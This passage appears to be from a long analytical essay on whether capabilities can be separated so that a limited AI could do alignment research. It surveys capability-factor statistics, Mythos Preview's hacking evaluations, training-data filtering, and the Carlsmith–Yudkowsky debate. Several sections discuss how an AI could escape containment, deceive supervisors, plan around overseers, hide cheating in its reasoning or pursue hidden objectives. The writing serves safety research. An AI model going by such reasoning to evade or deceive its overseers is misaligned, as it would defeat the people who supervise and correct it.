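*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tabulates the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, with a row for each model and a column for each test. It rescales each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counts for more just because its scores are more spread out. It then uses *principal component analysis*, which gives each test a weight and adds up each model's weighted scores. The method picks the weights that maximise the variance of these totals across models, on the condition that the squares of the weights add up to 1.

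If all the weights are positive, a higher score on any test raises the total, and the totals measure a *general capability factor*. This factor is the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the differences between the models' scores.

The share of variance that the factor explains is the variance of the totals divided by the number of tests. With two tests whose correlation is *r*, the share is (1 + *r*)/2, so a correlation of 0.8 gives 90%. Even two unrelated tests give 50%, because one dimension out of two has to explain at least half. With *n* tests that all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the share is

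(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

If the correlation *r* between every pair of tests is 0.5, the first principal component explains 60% of the variance with five tests and 51% with fifty. A high share is therefore stronger evidence that abilities rise together when there are many tests.

Ren and colleagues found a share of 70.8% for the chat models and 78.3% for 27 base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants.

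The Epoch Capabilities Index reaches a single number by another route. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the index relies on item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Each model gets a capability *C*, and each test gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. Epoch AI fits all of these together so that a model's expected score on a test is roughly

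1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models and tests on the same scale, so researchers can compare two models that never took the same test. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50%, and the test's slope determines how quickly scores rise above that as capability increases.

### How much one number explains

The index combines 39 tests, and a model's index score predicts its results on them quite well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the underlying data. The first component explains about half the variance and has positive weights on all the main tests. The second is barely larger than random data would produce. It favours models that are good at working independently on a computer but poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring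 models on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Later models fit the same pattern, though less closely. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude have done better on software tests than their general score would predict, and worse on mathematics. For Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the mathematics score was within one point of the general score, so the gap in mathematics may be closing.

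Other researchers have found larger first components. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten tests. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports a figure of 80% across 14 models and 950 measures. The remaining 20% was too large to be explained by measurement error and was spread over many small components. That is roughly what one would expect if each model had a general level of ability and many minor strengths and weaknesses.

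The share depends heavily on the choice of models and tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found 90% for 19 models on five tests, compared with the 40–60% usual for human intelligence tests. On a set of four tests, the share was 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among four models released after companies began to train models to reason at length. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional. The *ADELE technical blog* mentions two earlier analyses of language models, one of which found three factors while the other found only one.

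Some of the correlation is due to age. Children with bigger shoes know more words because feet and vocabularies both grow with age. A model from 2019 will likewise do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test, whether or not the tests have anything in common. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures, in which the median rank correlation between tests is 0.73 overall, 0.79 within the same field and 0.68 across different fields. The small difference between fields suggests that general progress matters much more than particular subjects, but it doesn't show that progress in one subject causes progress in another.

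### Why a correlation does not settle the matter

Suppose that a model's research skill is *g* + *a* and its dangerous skill is *g* + *b*, where *g* is a general ability that both depend on, and *a* and *b* are abilities that matter for only one of them. The three vary independently across models, *g* with a variance of 9 and *a* and *b* with a variance of 1 each. Both skills then have a variance of 10, and their covariance is 9, so the correlation is

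9/√(10 × 10) = 0.9.

The two skills could be separated because *a* and *b* are independent by construction, even though plotting one skill against the other would show a narrow band. A developer who found out how to raise *a* and lower *b* could have a model with *g* = 3, *a* = 2 and *b* = −2, which would score 5 for research and only 1 for danger.

If the three quantities follow normal distributions, about one model in 2,000 would have an *a* of at least 2 and a *b* of −2 or less. A table of 40 models would almost certainly contain no such model. But the table records what developers have built, usually while trying to make a model good at everything, and developers who wanted this combination wouldn't have to rely on chance to get it.

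The example also shows that separation has limits. Suppose useful work requires a research score of 8 and a catastrophe requires a dangerous score of 6. If *a* and *b* are equal, a model becomes dangerous before it becomes useful. With *a* = 2 and *b* = −2, a model is useful and not dangerous if *g* is at least 6 but less than 8. Once *g* reaches 8, general ability makes the model dangerous despite the low *b*, and the developer has to lower *b* further each time *g* rises.

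The statistics don't require *g* to be one thing inside the model. Krakauer recalls an old dispute in psychology over the same point. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general intelligence explained it. Godfrey Thomson replied that the tests might draw on overlapping sets of small abilities. Suppose research and dangerous work each draw on 100 small, independent abilities of equal importance and have 90 in common. The correlation is again 0.9, although there is no general ability. A developer could then weaken the dangerous skill by removing the ten abilities that research doesn't use, and if one of them was essential to causing harm, removing it might be enough to prevent the harm.

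Epoch AI makes a similar distinction between two worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer can't improve a model at one without improving it at the rest. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, which they do because customers want models that can do many things. Test scores would look about the same in both worlds. The analyst takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Companies' heavy spending on training material for particular industries also fits that world, though they might spend the money even if training on one industry carried over well to others.

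The contingent world would be much better for limited AI, because a developer could leave out a dangerous ability by not funding its development. This would not work in the deep world, where the dangerous ability would not be separate from the others.

The table of models has two other gaps. First, it contains hardly any specialists. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model can get a low index score and still be very capable in its own field, and most specialists can't take enough of the tests to get a score. Correlations among general models can't show whether a specialist could have one ability without the others. Second, the analysis can't show how an ability relates to others if almost every model has it or almost every model lacks it, because there are too few differences for a factor to explain. For example, if no model in the table can yet plan against determined opponents, the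 table can't show which other abilities rise with that one.

An experiment would be better evidence than a correlation. A developer could train a model only on research tasks and then measure how much its dangerous skills improved. In the example, training that raised *a* alone would leave the dangerous score unchanged, while training that raised *g* would raise both scores equally. A developer could also try to remove a dangerous skill and measure how much research skill was lost. One clear success on a model good enough for the research in question would show that the two skills can be separated, but showing that they can't be would require every serious method to fail on such models.

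### Hacking skill that came with coding skill

Computer security provides the best evidence that an AI can develop a dangerous ability without anyone intending it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes these skills to the model's ability to reason and to write code on its own. The investor Tunguz quotes a stronger statement from Anthropic's security team: "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." The team said the capabilities had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

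Anthropic knows what it trained the model on, so its account is good evidence. But a company can supply what an ability needs without deliberately training for it. Models learn from public text that includes many descriptions of past security flaws, and learning to repair faulty code requires learning what faults look like. Anthropic hasn't published a comparison with an otherwise identical model that never saw such material. Its account therefore supports a close tie between coding and hacking but doesn't show how much of the hacking skill would have appeared without that material.

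Independent tests confirm that the ability is real. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

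The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no defenders or defensive software, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AI Security Institute staff concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. That ability is a large part of one harmful skill, but the staff couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

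Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security tests into a separate index, which puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The size of this lead doesn't show whether the model is ahead because it is better at everything or because something in its training helped with security in particular. The advance was uneven within security. Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at exploiting known flaws, but Epoch AI couldn't tell how much better it was at finding new ones. Companies reported a much larger number of serious flaws after they gained access to the model, but they had also started to spend much more on looking for them. When the maintainers of curl, one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, tried the model, it found one minor flaw.

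OpenAI reported a similar case in *Path to Astra* (2026). The company named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber ability, the highest in its safety framework. The model is also among the best in the world at mathematics. This is evidence against the hope that a general-purpose model can be brilliant at mathematics and harmless at everything else. It doesn't show that learning mathematics made the model good at hacking, since OpenAI also trains its models to write software.

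Claude's record suggests that hacking is more closely related to programming than to mathematics. Its models were consistently strong at programming but lagged in mathematics, and one of them still made the largest jump in security. In the terms of the example, coding and hacking probably share almost everything, so *b* is small, while mathematics and hacking may share less. This is a concern for an AI meant to run experiments on other AI systems, because it would have to be a good programmer and so would probably be good at hacking too.

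### Blocking an ability without removing it

Most people who use these models can't get them to attack anything, because companies train them to refuse and add *classifiers*, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. Refusal training changes how a model tends to respond, and classifiers limit what people can get out of it, but neither removes the model's ability to carry out attacks.

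Anthropic's products show that a model can retain an ability that its safeguards block. In October 2026 the company announced three levels of access that let qualifying security professionals use its most capable models with fewer blocks. Lifting the blocks would be pointless if the models had lost the ability. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5, except where its classifiers trigger and its performance drops to about that of the older Opus 4.8. A gap that appears only when a classifier triggers is no evidence that the model itself lacks the skill, though it might make Fable 5's test scores look like those of the specialist that advocates of limited AI want.

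Dispositions don't follow general capability in any simple way. Ren and colleagues found that models' scores on a test of whether they know common moral judgments had a correlation of 82% with their capability scores, as high as for many ordinary tests of ability. But more capable chat models did worse on tests of behaviour. For example, scores on a test of whether models avoid repeating a user's opinion back had a correlation of −67% with capability. A model can therefore become better at recognising what people consider wrong without becoming more inclined to avoid it.

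No one has found a general safety factor to match the general capability factor. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) describes an exploratory analysis of 18 models in which the first component explained 48.7% of the variance. On that component, a test of refusing harmful tasks had the opposite sign to two measures of capability. The refusal test's sign flipped when the researchers left out Meta's models, so they declined to infer any underlying factor. Results about how models behave seem to depend a lot on which companies' models are included, as one would expect if each company trains behaviour differently.

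A good classifier may still stop a criminal who has no other way to use the model. But blocking an ability doesn't turn the model into a limited AI, which has to lack the ability itself.

### Why biology looks different

Models have become dangerous in computer security faster than in biology, at least by the companies' own thresholds. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reaches its CB-1 threshold, for help making known chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2, for new and worse ones. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes how the company approaches such judgments, using automated tests for each threshold, probing by experts, and trials that measure how much the model helps people plan work in biology.

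By itself, the Opus 5.5 result is weak evidence for separation. CB-2 is harder than CB-1, so a model whose abilities all rose along a single scale would also reach CB-1 first. Comparing biology with security would be better evidence, but their thresholds are not on a common scale, and no one can say that "Critical" in one company's framework is as hard to reach as CB-2 in another's. Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3* quotes the critic Gary Marcus, who claimed that Mythos Preview was no better at biology than the model before it and had just been tuned for particular things. If he is right, a large gain in coding and security came with little gain in biology. Zvi concedes that the model doesn't score higher on every test, but still considers it substantially closer to AGI.

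Harm in biology also requires things a language model doesn't have. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial that tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Some could use AI models and the internet, while the others had only the internet. Over several weeks, they attempted a series of tasks related to work with viruses. Of those with AI, 5.2% finished the core series, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

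The AI group did do somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly reduced success or greatly increased it. Few people finished the whole series, so the trial was unlikely to detect any effect on completion unless it was very large. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and it measured what novices could do with help, not what an expert could do or what information the model itself contains.

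The trial still shows why a model with a high general score may not be equally dangerous in every field. A model that breaks into a network works entirely on a computer, in the same kind of environment where it learned to program. In biology, somebody has to handle the materials, and much of the skill is manual. An AI with poor access to laboratories is therefore less dangerous in biology than its test scores alone suggest. This protection would weaken if people connected the AI to automated laboratories or if it could direct skilled staff.

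### Leaving knowledge out

Specialised systems such as AlphaProof, which produces only formal proofs, are the clearest examples of separation. Most kinds of research have no equivalent of AlphaProof's proof checker, so a developer would have to start with a broadly capable system and keep particular knowledge out of it.

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed a way to separate the ability to learn from knowledge in superintelligent systems. He assumes that developers have an AI that can write better AIs. They ask it to rewrite an AI to be as small as possible while still passing tests of how well it can learn. ("MDL" stands for minimum description length, the length of the shortest full description of something.) Facts take up space, and a system can learn them later, so the smallest good learner should contain very few. The developers then teach each copy only what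 it needs for its job, and record everything they teach it. After each task they can restore a copy to its earlier state, so that it doesn't accumulate knowledge from the problems it has seen.

The proposal works best for knowledge that nobody could deduce. Drexler's example is vocabulary. An infant can learn any language, but no amount of intelligence would let it guess Chinese words without hearing or seeing some. Most of biology and history is like this too, because it depends on how things happened to turn out. Plans for acting in the outside world also need a lot of detail about that world, so shrinking the system should tend to remove such plans. Drexler admits that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge what a system could infer from samples of everyday knowledge, and that people could build a risky system out of safe specialists. He also assumes that developers carry out the proposal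 before the AI is likely to work against them.

Nobody has tried this with a superintelligence, but developers can do something simpler with ordinary models by removing dangerous documents from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). To filter the training text, they searched it for suspicious terms and then had another model judge the flagged documents. Filtering increased the computing required by less than 1%. The filtered models showed much less knowledge of dangerous biology than a model trained on the unfiltered text, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

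The more important result was that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. That was more than ten times better than methods that try to remove knowledge from a finished model. A little further training usually brings that knowledge back, which suggests that those methods only suppress it. Someone with the missing documents and enough computing power could presumably still teach the filtered models eventually.

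Later work has made removal more precise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. This removed as much of the unwanted knowledge as document filtering did, with less damage to other skills. The method also became more effective as the models grew. An unfiltered model could match their largest filtered models at medicine with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, though even those models were small by commercial standards.

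Filtering depends on labelling the data correctly, and nobody can label an internet's worth of text without mistakes. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this by steering what a model learns about a chosen subject into particular parameters and then deleting those parameters. They used the method to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a common unlearning method, which makes a model forget after it has been trained.

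These experiments are good evidence that *b* can change separately from *g* when *b* consists of specialised facts. Removing such facts seems unlikely to hinder alignment research much, because a system that studies neural networks has little need to know about dangerous viruses. But the models were small, and none could do original research. A much better reasoner might reconstruct some of the missing knowledge from related science that the filter had left in. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could use dangerous information if someone gave it to them, for example through a search tool. An AI research assistant that couldn't look things up would be considerably less useful, so developers would probably have to filter what it reads as well as its training data.

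### Reasoning and planning

Knowledge seems much easier to remove than reasoning or planning. A fact about a virus appears in a limited number of documents, which developers can find and delete. But a model learns to plan from many kinds of text, including recipes, detective stories, legal arguments and computer programs, and from every long task that it learns to complete. Removing all of these would also leave the model unable to help with research.

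Drexler's scheme deliberately leaves these skills in place. He expects the smallest good learner to keep the formal sciences, which he says include mathematics, logic and computer science, because a good learner needs something of that kind. Keeping them would be fine if the worry were biological weapons, but it would leave in place most of the dangerous skill if the worry were an AI escaping through the computers it runs on.

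Developers could still filter out particular facts about security, such as the details of known flaws in widely used software. This would probably make a model slower to attack real systems. But software is available to anyone, and a model that can read code closely may find the flaws itself. Mythos Preview found previously undocumented flaws in old, heavily tested programs. Filtering therefore removes less danger in a subject where the model can work out the missing knowledge from material it needs for its job.

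Manipulation can probably only partly be separated from the abilities that alignment research needs. An AI that had never read about people would be bad at deceiving them, but current models learn language from human writing, most of which shows people trying to influence one another. Developers could leave manuals of propaganda and fraud out of the training data, and perhaps most details about the staff who supervise the AI. But if they removed everything that shows how people respond to arguments, the model wouldn't understand its instructions.

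A developer might instead limit how far ahead a model can plan, by training it only on short tasks or by wiping its memory after each one, as Drexler suggests. Wiping the memory limits the model's access to its past work more than its ability, so someone who stole the model could stop wiping it. Training only on short tasks would change the model's ability, but Yudkowsky's doubt about whether such limits hold applies here too.

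No one has yet published an experiment on planning like the one O'Brien and colleagues did on biology. In such an experiment, developers would train a capable model to be good at research but poor at planning against people, then test whether further training quickly restored the missing skill. This would be hard because researchers would need a model large enough to be useful and a test of planning against people that it couldn't pass through general cleverness alone. If the experiment succeeded, it would be the strongest evidence available for limited AI. If it failed, developers could still keep an AI ignorant of particular dangers, but they would have to assume that any AI able to plan difficult research could also plan around the people supervising it.

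## What alignment research requires, task by task

Much alignment research requires no difficult planning. A researcher may repair a crashed script one day and consider whether the experiment could have answered the question the next. An AI might be excellent at repairing scripts but very bad at judging experiments, so how capable it must be to be useful depends on which tasks people want to hand over.

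### Three ways of checking research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate is *improving a number*, where success means a better result on a precise measure. Much of the research on making AI more capable is like this, and so is some alignment research. For example, developers can train a model to lie or flatter less often on a fixed set of tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems propose the methods for this kind of training.

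In *normal science*, researchers ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and whether an explanation fits the data. They can still test an explanation by working out what else it predicts. One of Carlsmith's examples is the finding by Betley and colleagues (2025) that models trained to write insecure code became misaligned in other ways. Another is the work by Marks and colleagues (2025) testing whether auditors could uncover a model's hidden objective. Carlsmith also includes mathematics in this category, because people are good at checking proofs.

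*Conceptual research* is work that people have to judge by reasoning and argument, without experiments or proofs, and they don't learn the right answer afterwards. Philosophy and long-range forecasting are the standard examples. In alignment, conceptual research includes describing dangers that no AI poses yet, defining what an agent is, and making the overall case that a system is safe.

The categories sort work by how people check it, so they are a poor guide to how much thought it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because it made predictions that astronomers could test. Work can also change category. Deceptive AI was once a purely theoretical subject, but researchers now run experiments on it.

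The table below applies this scheme to seven tasks, mostly following Carlsmith's examples. In the last two columns, italics mark what comes from a source. Yudkowsky names the subjects in the third column, Anthropic's security team links Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its coding skill, and Carlsmith reports the worry about interpretability. Everything else, including the matching of subjects to tasks, is a judgement.

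| Task | How people check it | Abilities it needs | Danger of those abilities in other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and debugging experiments | Normal science | Programming, tracing faults, working alone on a computer | High: *skill at coding brings skill at hacking* |
| Building tests | Improving a number; normal science | Programming, guessing how a model might cheat | Moderate: knowing what tests miss makes it easier to evade them |
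| Interpretability | Normal science | Programming, statistics, finding patterns in a lot of data | Low apart from the programming, but *the results may also speed up work on capabilities* |
| Finding failure modes | Normal science if researchers can trigger the failure; otherwise conceptual | *Computer security, adversarial situations, detailed thinking about how AI fails* | High: finding a system's weak points is most of the work of attacking it |
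| Designing training methods | Improving a number; normal science | *AI design*, a feel for which experiments are worth running | High: the same skill could produce a stronger successor |
| Proving theorems | Normal science, by formal proof | Mathematics | Low in most fields, higher in cryptography |
| Framing the problem | Conceptual | Philosophical judgement, *human psychology, game theory* | Uncertain: parts of it would help with strategy and persuasion |

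Theorem proving and interpretability look like the best tasks for a limited AI. Yudkowsky is generally pessimistic about checking alignment research, but he makes an exception for interpretability because people can see the results and verify that they are good. Most interpretability work takes a lot of programming, but an AI that only analysed data from experiments people had already run would need much less. That would be close to Ngo's idea of an AI that studies a file of results from a particle accelerator.

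### Why checkable work may need less ability

An AI can make up for poor judgement by making many attempts if somebody can tell which ones succeeded. Suppose each of its ideas has a 2% chance of being right, independently of the others. If a test reliably picks out the right ideas, 100 attempts give an 87% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87).

Suppose the test still passes every right idea but also passes 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, 2 right ideas and about 10 wrong ones would pass on average, so only about one accepted idea in six would be right. For most accepted ideas to be right, the AI would have to be right more than 9% of the time, rather than 2%. An AI therefore has to be more capable to do useful work when checking is weak, even if the task is no harder.

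Empirical alignment research is unusually easy to check in some respects. Carlsmith notes that researchers can read and change anything inside a model, run experiments at computer speed, and often need much less computing power than capabilities researchers do. But a score can improve while the problem remains. In an example Carlsmith cites, Baker and colleagues (2025) found that training a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning hid its cheating without eliminating it.

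In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, one critic argues that normal science depends on conceptual thinking much more than the scheme suggests. The critic had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, and found two figures, about 10 milliseconds and about 1 millisecond. Repeating the experiments would only reproduce both numbers. According to the critic, the figures differed because one experiment rested on an assumption the researchers hadn't noticed. An AI trained only to get experimental results might conclude that biology is messy and move on.

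Carlsmith replies that coming up with the explanation takes conceptual thinking, but that people could test it once an AI had suggested it. The critic doesn't think that is enough, because people can usually check an AI's claim that a paper has overlooked something, but not a claim that it has overlooked nothing. Carlsmith answers that, as long as the AI isn't deliberately holding back, companies face the same difficulty when they ask for a better AI design, so they have good reason to solve it.

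This exchange weakens the case for a limited AI scientist. An AI that can spot an unstated assumption in neuroscience can probably spot one in a security system too. An assistant that only runs the experiments people give it would need less of this ability, but then people would have to spot the assumptions themselves.

### Why conceptual research may matter most

Researchers can't safely run the experiment they care about most, which is to give a superintelligence a real chance to take over the world and see whether it does. Carlsmith thinks other experiments can still be useful. Before ever handing his friend Bob a butcher's knife, he can be confident that Bob won't stab him with it. But someone has to argue that an AI's behaviour in safe tests is a good guide to its behaviour when it could take over, and part of that argument will be conceptual.

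People have a poor record of settling arguments about alignment. Yudkowsky says the effective altruism movement spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Christiano, although he considers both of them honest. An AI's arguments may be even harder to judge, since people won't know whether it is being honest.

Carlsmith assumes that getting all the way to a safe superintelligence requires a good deal of new conceptual research, but he is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP doesn't. He thinks an MVP mainly requires a very large amount of the experimental work that people are already doing. He compares this to building an AI that can do physics, which needn't take much new physics. He also thinks automated experimenters could work out how to check conceptual research. For example, they could leave recent string theory results out of an AI's training, then test whether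 physicists from other fields could use the AI to reproduce them.

This order of work suits limited AI, because the systems people need first would do the research that is easiest to check. But Carlsmith says even an alignment MVP might require a conceptual breakthrough that people can't make alone, in which case this order would fail.

Conceptual research could also be easy to automate. Carlsmith finds current models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and philosophy doesn't have to wait for experiments. If so, AI systems might soon write excellent conceptual research, but people would still struggle to tell it from work that only looked excellent.

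### Dangerous subjects

Yudkowsky thinks alignment is close to the worst subject to give an AI. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, he says an AI solving alignment must understand AI design, game theory, computer security and adversarial situations, and think in detail about how AI systems fail. If it is a language model, it will also be very good at human psychology, because it has learned to predict what people write next.

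Each of these subjects would naturally come up in alignment research, and an AI could misuse each one. An AI that knows how to give another AI lasting goals could choose its successor's goals. Someone designing a secure container for an AI has to work out how the AI could escape. A researcher predicting whether a model will behave differently when people are watching has to reason about what the model would gain by deceiving them. An AI that wanted to deceive people would have to reason the same way about itself.

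Yudkowsky would prefer to use AI to make people smarter. The AI would collect people's genomes, compare them with what those people had achieved in life, and work out how the relevant proteins interact. It would then suggest treatments for adults, since he thinks there is no time to raise children. It would need to understand only biology, and Yudkowsky has suggested not training it on internet text. The smarter people would then solve alignment themselves.

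He says that a very smart AI that understands biology is dangerous, and that anyone who tries this plan will probably die. He claims only that alignment research is worse. Even that isn't obvious, because biology is one of the few subjects in which an AI could help an ordinary criminal kill a great many people. The plan avoids most of the subjects that would help an AI deceive its supervisors, but it requires the AI to understand biology, which would help it do harm if it got free.

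Carlsmith agrees that alignment research involves more dangerous subjects than narrower kinds of science, and that this counts in favour of the narrower kinds. But he replies that frontier models will have been exposed to all these subjects anyway, since avoiding them entirely would take a big departure from the usual training on internet text. Alignment research would require the models to engage with the subjects much more, but he thinks the extra risk is worth taking. He adds that most plans to enhance human intelligence require people to hold back AI development for a long time, and that biological humans can't be copied or run faster.

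The reply is strongest for a model that has finished training. If such a model already knows a lot about hacking and persuasion, asking it to check an interpretability result teaches it nothing lasting about either. The reply is weaker if developers train the model to be good at alignment research, because practising getting past security measures in thousands of tasks could make it a much better attacker than reading about them would.

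Carlsmith's reply also assumes standard training, which developers could change. O'Brien and colleagues removed much of the dangerous biology knowledge from small models with few drawbacks, so changing the training needn't do much harm. But the subjects on Yudkowsky's list, which don't include biology, would be much harder to remove from an AI that does alignment research. It needs programming and AI design for its work and some psychology to understand its instructions. If it were good at mathematics, it could also rediscover a good deal of game theory.

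Developers might want to keep an AI from knowing whether it is doing original research or taking a test whose answer they already know. A commenter on *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, a 2025 post by the safety researcher Josh Clymer, argues that this would require severe limits on what the AI knows, which could cripple it for many kinds of research.

Filtering therefore does little to protect against the dangers Yudkowsky lists if the AI has to do alignment research. It could do much more for his biology AI, which doesn't need to know about computer security or the people supervising it. This makes the gap between the two plans wider than Carlsmith's reply suggests for anyone prepared to train a model from scratch, but the gap is much smaller for anyone using an ordinary frontier model for both.

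### Whether alignment research is "AGI-complete"

Some critics go further and suspect that alignment research is *AGI-complete*, meaning that any AI able to do it could do practically every other intellectual task. The term is modeled on "NP-complete" in computer science. A problem is NP-complete if its solutions can be checked quickly and every other problem with quickly checkable solutions can be quickly converted into it, so a fast method for solving one NP-complete problem would solve them all quickly.

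One critic of OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research doubts that the research will turn out to be easier than every dangerous task. The critic compares writing a book as valuable as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with driving from New York to San Francisco without human help, and offers to bet that AI will be able to make the drive no later than three months after it can write the book. The critic says a well-trained chimpanzee might have a 0.1% chance of completing the drive, but no chimpanzee could write anything like the book.

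This shows at most that the book is harder than the drive. To show that alignment research is AGI-complete, someone would have to explain how an AI could use its ability to do that research to do everything else. Computer scientists prove such connections between NP-complete problems, but the critic knows of no rigorous treatment of AGI-completeness. One list of suggested AGI-complete tasks includes recognising objects in images, which specialised systems now do well although they can do little else.

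The claim that an AI able to do useful alignment research would already be dangerous also treats a whole field as one task. An AI that had to do all the research alone would need the highest level of each ability that any of the tasks requires, but one that only contributed would need just enough ability for a single task. For example, framing the problem might require general intelligence, while debugging experiments doesn't.

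Carlsmith's alignment MVP has to perform all the intellectual tasks in alignment research. A critic commenting on his essay notes that this is in tension with his suggestion that individual AIs could work on limited, short-term tasks, since one of the research tasks is to make sure that all the pieces add up to a coherent plan. Carlsmith answers that very little in his essay depends on short-sighted AI, and that it is safer to assume the systems can make and follow long-term plans. That assumption is reasonable for an alignment MVP, but it means giving up most of the hope that such a system could be a limited AI.

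The same critic suggests that a million fast-thinking AIs with Stalin's abilities would have a better chance of taking control than of doing alignment research. Carlsmith allows that such a range of ability may exist, though he doesn't treat it as the central case. If it does, some systems could have the abilities needed to gain power without those needed for research. This would count against the idea of AGI-completeness, but it wouldn't help the case for limited AI, because these systems would be dangerous without being useful.

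### Whether ordinary machine-learning work is most of what is needed

In his post, Clymer concludes that safety researchers should mainly work on detecting and preventing serious misalignment in AIs at about human level, which he thinks is an experimental problem. He would have developers defer to AIs on the rest once those AIs do research as well as the best people and honestly report what they find. He compares the human role to sweeping in curling, where players brush the ice to guide a stone that is already moving.

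One commenter on Clymer's post says that just speeding up safety work requires much less than this. The commenter thinks that AIs able to carry out week-long machine-learning tasks could plausibly make safety work five to ten times as fast, even if they never had an interesting idea, provided they were cheap and fast enough. A critic replies that more than 90% of the work would have to consist of such tasks, because people would spend a lot of time explaining what they wanted, reading the results and correcting mistakes.

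The critic's figure is about right if supervision takes even a modest amount of time. Suppose AIs instantly finish a share *s* of the work, and supervising them takes people 10% of the time they would have needed to do that share themselves. The research then becomes 1/(1 − 0.9*s*) times as fast. A fivefold gain requires AIs to do 89% of the work, and a tenfold gain requires them to do all of it. If supervision took no time, 80% and 90% would be enough.

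The two also disagree about what the work consists of. The optimistic participant thinks "prosaic and relatively unenlightened" machine-learning research, done without any deep understanding of intelligence, can greatly reduce the danger. The critic calls this a wild guess and says real alignment depends on people deeply understanding intelligence and agency. If ordinary research were enough, the critic asks, why not write out the plan and ask a funder to spend a billion dollars on it now? The optimistic participant replies that much of the work will be far easier once there are powerful AIs to experiment on, and that money alone wouldn't get thousands of researchers to do it well.

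The optimist asks how far each piece of work lowers the risk, rather than what it takes to "solve" alignment. One guess is that a very large amount of ordinary research, done very well, might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%. The critic doubts this because the resulting measures would tend to succeed or fail together. Five independent measures that each removed 37% of the remaining risk would bring 50% down to about 5%. But suppose all five rely on one assumption that has an even chance of being false, and none of them helps if it is. The risk is then 5% if the assumption is true and 50% if it is false, or 27.5% on average.

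Judging whether the measures share an assumption like that is conceptual research, which is very different from ordinary machine-learning work. Even someone who expects the machine-learning work to provide most of the benefit therefore needs a little conceptual research. People might do that part themselves, and this seems the best division of labour for limited AI.

The danger would still depend on which ordinary tasks the AI was good at. One commenter vaguely recalls Clymer saying in 2023 that AIs good at writing code but "dumb in other ways" would be enough to speed up interpretability. Such an AI might have seemed harmless then, but after Mythos Preview, developers would have to expect it to be good at breaking into computers.

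### Soares on reflection

Soares thinks that doing good research can change what an AI wants in dangerous ways. He discussed this with Karnofsky in late 2022, and Karnofsky summarised the exchange in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*.

In one thought experiment, developers train a model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3, mainly to predict text, then use a small amount of further training to make it imitate an alignment researcher called Alice. Karnofsky chose this method because it looked safe. A perfect copy of Alice would behave as well as she does.

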